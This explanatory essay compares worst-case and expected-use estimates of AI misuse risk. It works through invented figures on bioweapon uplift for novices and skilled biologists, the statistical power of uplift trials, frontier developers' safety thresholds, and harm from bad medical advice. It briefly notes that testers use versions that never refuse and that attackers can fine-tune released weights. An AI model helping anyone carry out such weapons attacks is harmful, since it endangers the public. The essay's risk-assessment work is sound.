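Testers can learn more from a success by trying to repeat it. Epoch AI normally gives each model four attempts at each open problem, and it plans to copy techniques from recent discoveries and publish the results. That should show whether the techniques work on other problems or only on the ones that made the news. Attackers won't volunteer their failures, but AI companies could at least publish how many of the people they ban for misuse appear to have got what they wanted.

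## Worst-case and expected-use estimates of risk

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much harm people could do with it. A *worst-case estimate* assumes the most capable plausible user and strong elicitation. An *expected-use estimate* averages over the people likely to use the model and what they are likely to achieve. The two estimates can differ sharply for the same model, because a model that is useless to almost everyone may still be very useful to a few.

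### Adding up groups of users

To make an expected-use estimate, first divide people into groups, such as novices and trained biologists. For each group, multiply the number of people by the chance that one of them tries to cause harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, and the harm a success would do. Then add up the groups and subtract the same sum for a world without the model:

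Added harm = Σ (N × t₁ × s₁ × h₁) − Σ (N × t₀ × s₀ × h₀)

N is the number of people in a group, t is the chance that one of them tries, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm. The subscript is 1 with the model and 0 without it.

In an invented example, a billion people have no relevant training and five million have a good deal of it. One person in a million in each group tries to make a weapon, which gives 1,000 novices and five skilled people.

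| Group | People who try | Chance of success without the model | With the model | Expected successes without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Skilled people | 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 1,005 | 0.015% | 0.045% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The five skilled people account for two thirds of the increase. If each of their successes did ten times as much harm as a novice's, they would account for about 95% of the added harm.

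Average uplift is misleading here. The average person who tries gains 0.03 percentage points, but a novice gains only a third of that and a skilled person gains more than 130 times as much. Even a perfectly accurate trial of novices would measure an increase of only 0.01 percentage points and leave out most of the danger.

The chance that people try matters just as much, and no trial measures it. If the model encouraged another 1,000 novices to make an attempt, the novices' expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, a larger increase than the skilled group's.

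Researchers couldn't measure such small chances of success directly either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, they would need about 235,000 novices in each group of a trial. Detecting the rise from 1% to 5% would take about 280 skilled people in each group, which is still 11 times as many biologists as OpenAI recruited for its GPT-4 trial. Researchers therefore set harmless tasks that people complete far more often, and someone then has to estimate what the results imply about a real attack.

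### What a worst case leaves out

The worst-case estimate in the example, a 5% chance that a skilled person using the model succeeds, is one of the numbers in the sum. Using it to compare risks also requires knowing how many such people exist and how often they try.

Suppose a model could help with two kinds of attack, neither of which is possible without it. The most capable plausible attacker has a 50% chance of carrying out attack A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 5% chance of carrying out attack B, which would kill 100. Attack A is a hundred times worse per attempt, with 500 expected deaths compared with five. But if someone attempts A once a century and B ten times a year, A will kill an average of five people a year and B will kill 50.

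Developers mostly have to guess how often rare attacks will happen, and they may be reluctant to multiply a careful test result by a guess. But a developer that works on one risk before another has already made an assumption about frequencies, and writing it down at least lets other people argue with it.

An expected-use estimate also has to allow for abilities that the testers missed. Suppose tests suggest that a skilled attacker has a 1% chance of success with a model, but there is a 10% chance that the testers overlooked a method that would raise this to 20%. The expected chance of success is then 2.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), and more than two thirds of it comes from the method the testers may have missed.

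### From a laboratory result to a probability

One way to connect a trial to a real attack is to divide the attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. A novice in the example might have a 5% chance of mastering the laboratory work and a 0.2% chance of managing everything else, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, which gives the 0.01% overall chance in the table. If a model doubles the chance in the laboratory to 10% and changes nothing else, the overall chance doubles to 0.02%.

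The ratio measured in the laboratory therefore applies to the whole attack, but the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points in the laboratory to 0.01 points overall. Even the ratio may be too high, because people who succeed in the laboratory only with a model's help may be less able than those who could have succeeded alone, and more likely to fail later.

Hong and colleagues gave an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio on the core tasks in the Active Site trial. If that interval applied to the 1,000 novices, their expected successes with the model would be between about 0.02 and 0.26, compared with 0.1 without it. The doubling in the example is well within this range. The trial provides no information about the five skilled people.

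The other numbers are even less certain. If the number of attempts and the chance of getting through the remaining stages could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. An estimate that imprecise can't show whether a risk is acceptable, but it may be enough to show that one risk is far larger than another.

Forecasters can also skip the stages and estimate the final probability directly, as those surveyed by Parry and colleagues did when they lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such estimates are useful for comparing risks but very hard to check. At either rate, decades would probably pass without an outbreak, so it would take a long time to learn which estimate was better.

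### What developers promise and governments ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The three best-known companies start with a near-worst-case estimate, then consider likelihood when deciding how to respond.

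Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a model's strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider training the model further. They try to approximate the "high end of expected elicitation" by people who want to misuse the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better method.

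A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help people with a basic relevant technical background create a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering itself when connected to the right equipment. Once a model reaches either threshold, OpenAI considers how likely severe harm would be with safeguards in place.

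The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't say what probability would be low enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The wording may change soon, because OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

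Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For new weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and a model reaches the threshold if it could replace the world-class specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says it focuses on the kinds of team that real attackers could plausibly assemble, which limits how extreme this worst case is.

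Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the formula. A model reaches the framework's main threshold for these weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind also considers the likelihood of misuse, the size of the deployment and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It sets no numerical limit on the added harm and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

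For weapons risks, Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its own testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so for that risk it can also look at how much its models have sped up its own researchers. When the developer is probably the most capable user, the capability it draws out is a good basis for a worst-case estimate.

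AI companies use different baselines to calculate what a model adds. OpenAI's threshold for novices compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests comparing it with the best AI models of 2023 for new weapons.

Comparing a model with its current competitors would usually make the added risk look smaller. In the invented example, if skilled people could already reach 4% with a competitor's model, a new model that raised this to 5% would add only 0.05 expected successes instead of 0.2. This fairly describes what one release changes, but four developers could each add a percentage point, and each could truthfully call its contribution small.

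Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

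*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety measures that developers can adopt to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When signatories test a model, they should draw out as much of its ability as realistic misusers could, which calls for a worst-case test with a particular attacker in mind. They must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to the online reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They then use risk tiers with built-in safety margins to decide whether the risk is acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

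The United States has only draft advice at the national level. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on identifying, measuring and reducing misuse. It adds an appendix on ways to evaluate models.

### Whether novices or experts matter more

The invented example gives most of the weight to skilled people, but with other numbers most of it would go to novices. The United States has roughly 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would be about 300 people, of whom on average 0.2 would be biologists. To add as much expected harm as everyone else, the biologists would each have to gain about 1,500 times as many percentage points from a model.

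That threshold is high but not absurd. To meet it, a model that raised a novice's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would have to raise a biologist's by 1.5 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are a good reason not to dismiss experts as too few to matter. A group can also recruit people with the skills it lacks, which a count of individuals doesn't capture.

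Another argument for testing experts is that they may benefit from a model before novices do. Someone who already knows biology can ask better questions and reject bad answers. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial before strengthening safeguards, experts may already have had useful help for years.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Biologists gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though not significantly more. Several of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about.

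The companies' lower thresholds concern novices trying to make known weapons, and their higher thresholds concern experts or well-resourced teams trying to make new ones. This order seems to assume that models will be able to help novices before they can help experts. But a model that helped a trained biologist with one missing step of a known method might fall below both thresholds, even though the biologist could be more dangerous than a novice who needs help with every step.

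To measure how much a model helps experts, researchers could have each expert do one task with it and a similar task without it, with half of them using the model first. This would compare each expert's performance with their own, which matters because experts range from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in the laboratory. The researchers would still need to find two tasks of similar difficulty, and doing one might help people with the other.

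Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Writing for METR, he warns that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the task is original research.

Trials with experts are worth running because public trials have mostly left experts out, and they could account for most of the added harm. Experts may also have a much higher chance of success to begin with, in which case researchers would need far fewer participants to detect a dangerous increase in that chance.

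### How far to trust trials and worst-case tests

Righetti thinks trials may be the best single source of evidence but shouldn't be the only one, partly because they may understate what experienced attackers can do. The Active Site trial also tested only one kind of danger. Even so, he thinks it showed that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

Newer models are usually in use by the time researchers publish a trial. The control group's results stay relevant longer because they don't depend on the model under test. Before the trial, people disagreed widely about how much novices could do with only the internet. METR notes that if a future trial finds uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, the existing baseline will make that result easier to interpret.

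Old trials can also show how much weight to give to faster tests. Developers used to rule out some dangers because their models scored below experts on written biology questions. Models now outscore experts on most of those tests, so developers can no longer rule out those dangers this way. If a trial shows that a model with a certain score gave novices little help, a developer can worry somewhat less about another model with a similar score, but can't conclude much about one that scores far higher.

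People make nearly the opposite objection to worst-case tests. If testers find no dangerous capability, someone can always suggest that better elicitation would have found one. If they do find one, reproducing it may take an expert, an expensive scaffold and a version of the model that never refuses, and few attackers have all three. No test result could lower such an estimate of risk, which would make the estimate useless for decisions.

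This is a fair objection to a worst case with no limits. But a developer could predict that no group with two trained biologists and $100,000 will get a workable protocol from a model within a year of its release. An outside team with the same resources could try to disprove that prediction before release.

A worst-case test can also exaggerate risk by leaving out part of the task. Suppose a model writes a correct protocol 80% of the time, but the most capable plausible attacker could carry out only 5% of correct protocols. The attacker's chance of success is then 4%, so treating the model's score as the worst case overstates the risk twentyfold. To correct this, the developer needs to know how much of the remaining work a skilled person could do, which testing average novices wouldn't show.

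### When a user's failure does the harm

The public is safer when users get little help with weapons from a model, but with medical advice, poor results may be what causes the harm. The same formula applies to medical advice if s is the chance that someone ends up with a harmful wrong answer. Most users aren't trying to hurt anybody, so t becomes the chance that they ask the model at all.

In the medical advice trial by Bean and colleagues, the models alone missed the relevant conditions in about 5% of cases, the control group in about 52% and people using the models in more than 65%. For 10,000 patients like those in the trial, the model-alone score suggests that switching to a chatbot would prevent about 4,700 missed conditions, but the results for real users suggest the opposite, an increase of about 1,300. A missed condition does not necessarily lead to an injury, and the trial found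 no detectable difference in the level of care people chose.

A better model could also lead to more missed conditions overall if its high test scores attract more patients. Suppose a new version cuts additional missed conditions from 13 to 9 per 100 users, but twice as many people use it. For every 100 original users, there would now be 200, with 18 additional missed conditions instead of 13.

To estimate the risk that a model's bad advice will harm its users, a cautious developer should test it with people who are frightened, confused or inclined to believe whatever it tells them, including in long conversations. The most capable users are less of a concern, since a doctor who lists every symptom and recognises a bad suggestion will probably be fine. Rare failures also matter, because a popular model has enough users for them to occur.

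The companies' policies on catastrophic risk aren't designed to detect harm from bad advice that injures people one at a time. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Bad advice could seriously injure thousands of people without any single catastrophic event. If 50 million users each faced an additional one-in-10,000 risk of serious injury, about 5,000 would be injured. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses a wide range of less severe harms. To estimate the harm from bad advice, it would need to know what ordinary users do with that advice.

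### Choosing an estimate for a decision

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and attackers can then train the model further, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The decision to publish should therefore rest on a worst-case estimate that also allows for better methods in the future.

Suppose five skilled people attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1% chance of success without the model. With the model, each person's chance is 2% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year as people build better tools. Over five years, the model adds 0.75 expected successes. If the developer had kept the weights private and fixed the problem after one year, the model would have added only 0.05. Tests on the day of release might have found only the first year's 2%.

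A low worst-case estimate of risk may be enough to approve a model's release. Developers may still have reason to release a model with a high estimate if attackers already have an equally capable one or the benefits are very large. Google DeepMind allows for releasing weights when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that judgement also requires an expected-use estimate.

METR argues that when a company keeps the model on its own servers, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. But the company can only partly reverse such a release, because closing an attacker's account doesn't take back a working protocol the attacker has already copied.

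A worst-case estimate is better for deciding when a company should start building safeguards. Righetti points out that the filters some companies use to block questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waits until a trial shows that it needs such filters, it may have to delay a release or rush to build them.

An expected-use estimate can show which safeguards are worth having. In the invented example, a filter might stop 99% of the novices and half of the skilled people from getting any help. It would stop nearly everyone who tries, but a third of the added successes would remain, almost all of them from skilled people. The company also has to count the scientists whose legitimate questions the filter blocks.

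Vetting customers changes which users count in an expected-use estimate of risk. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model, only to a small group of approved customers. Restricting access doesn't change the model's potential capability, but fewer people can use it and they should be less likely to misuse it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it checks at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for both a model's capabilities and its access.

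Ranking risks requires at least rough estimates of how often each one occurs. In the comparison of two attacks, B causes ten times as many deaths a year as A, so their order would change only if the estimated ratio of their frequencies were wrong by more than a factor of ten. A developer that can't rule out an error that large should treat the order as unsettled and find out more before deciding where to spend its money.

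Claims about benefits should rest on what typical users achieve with a model, compared with what they would have done otherwise. Anthropic has committed to explaining in regular reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Any such comparison has to measure benefits and risks by the same standard. A company would fail to do this if it cited a model's exam scores to show how much the model will help patients, but cited disappointing results from a trial of novices to show how little it will help attackers. It would be using potential capability for the benefits and realized capability for the risks.
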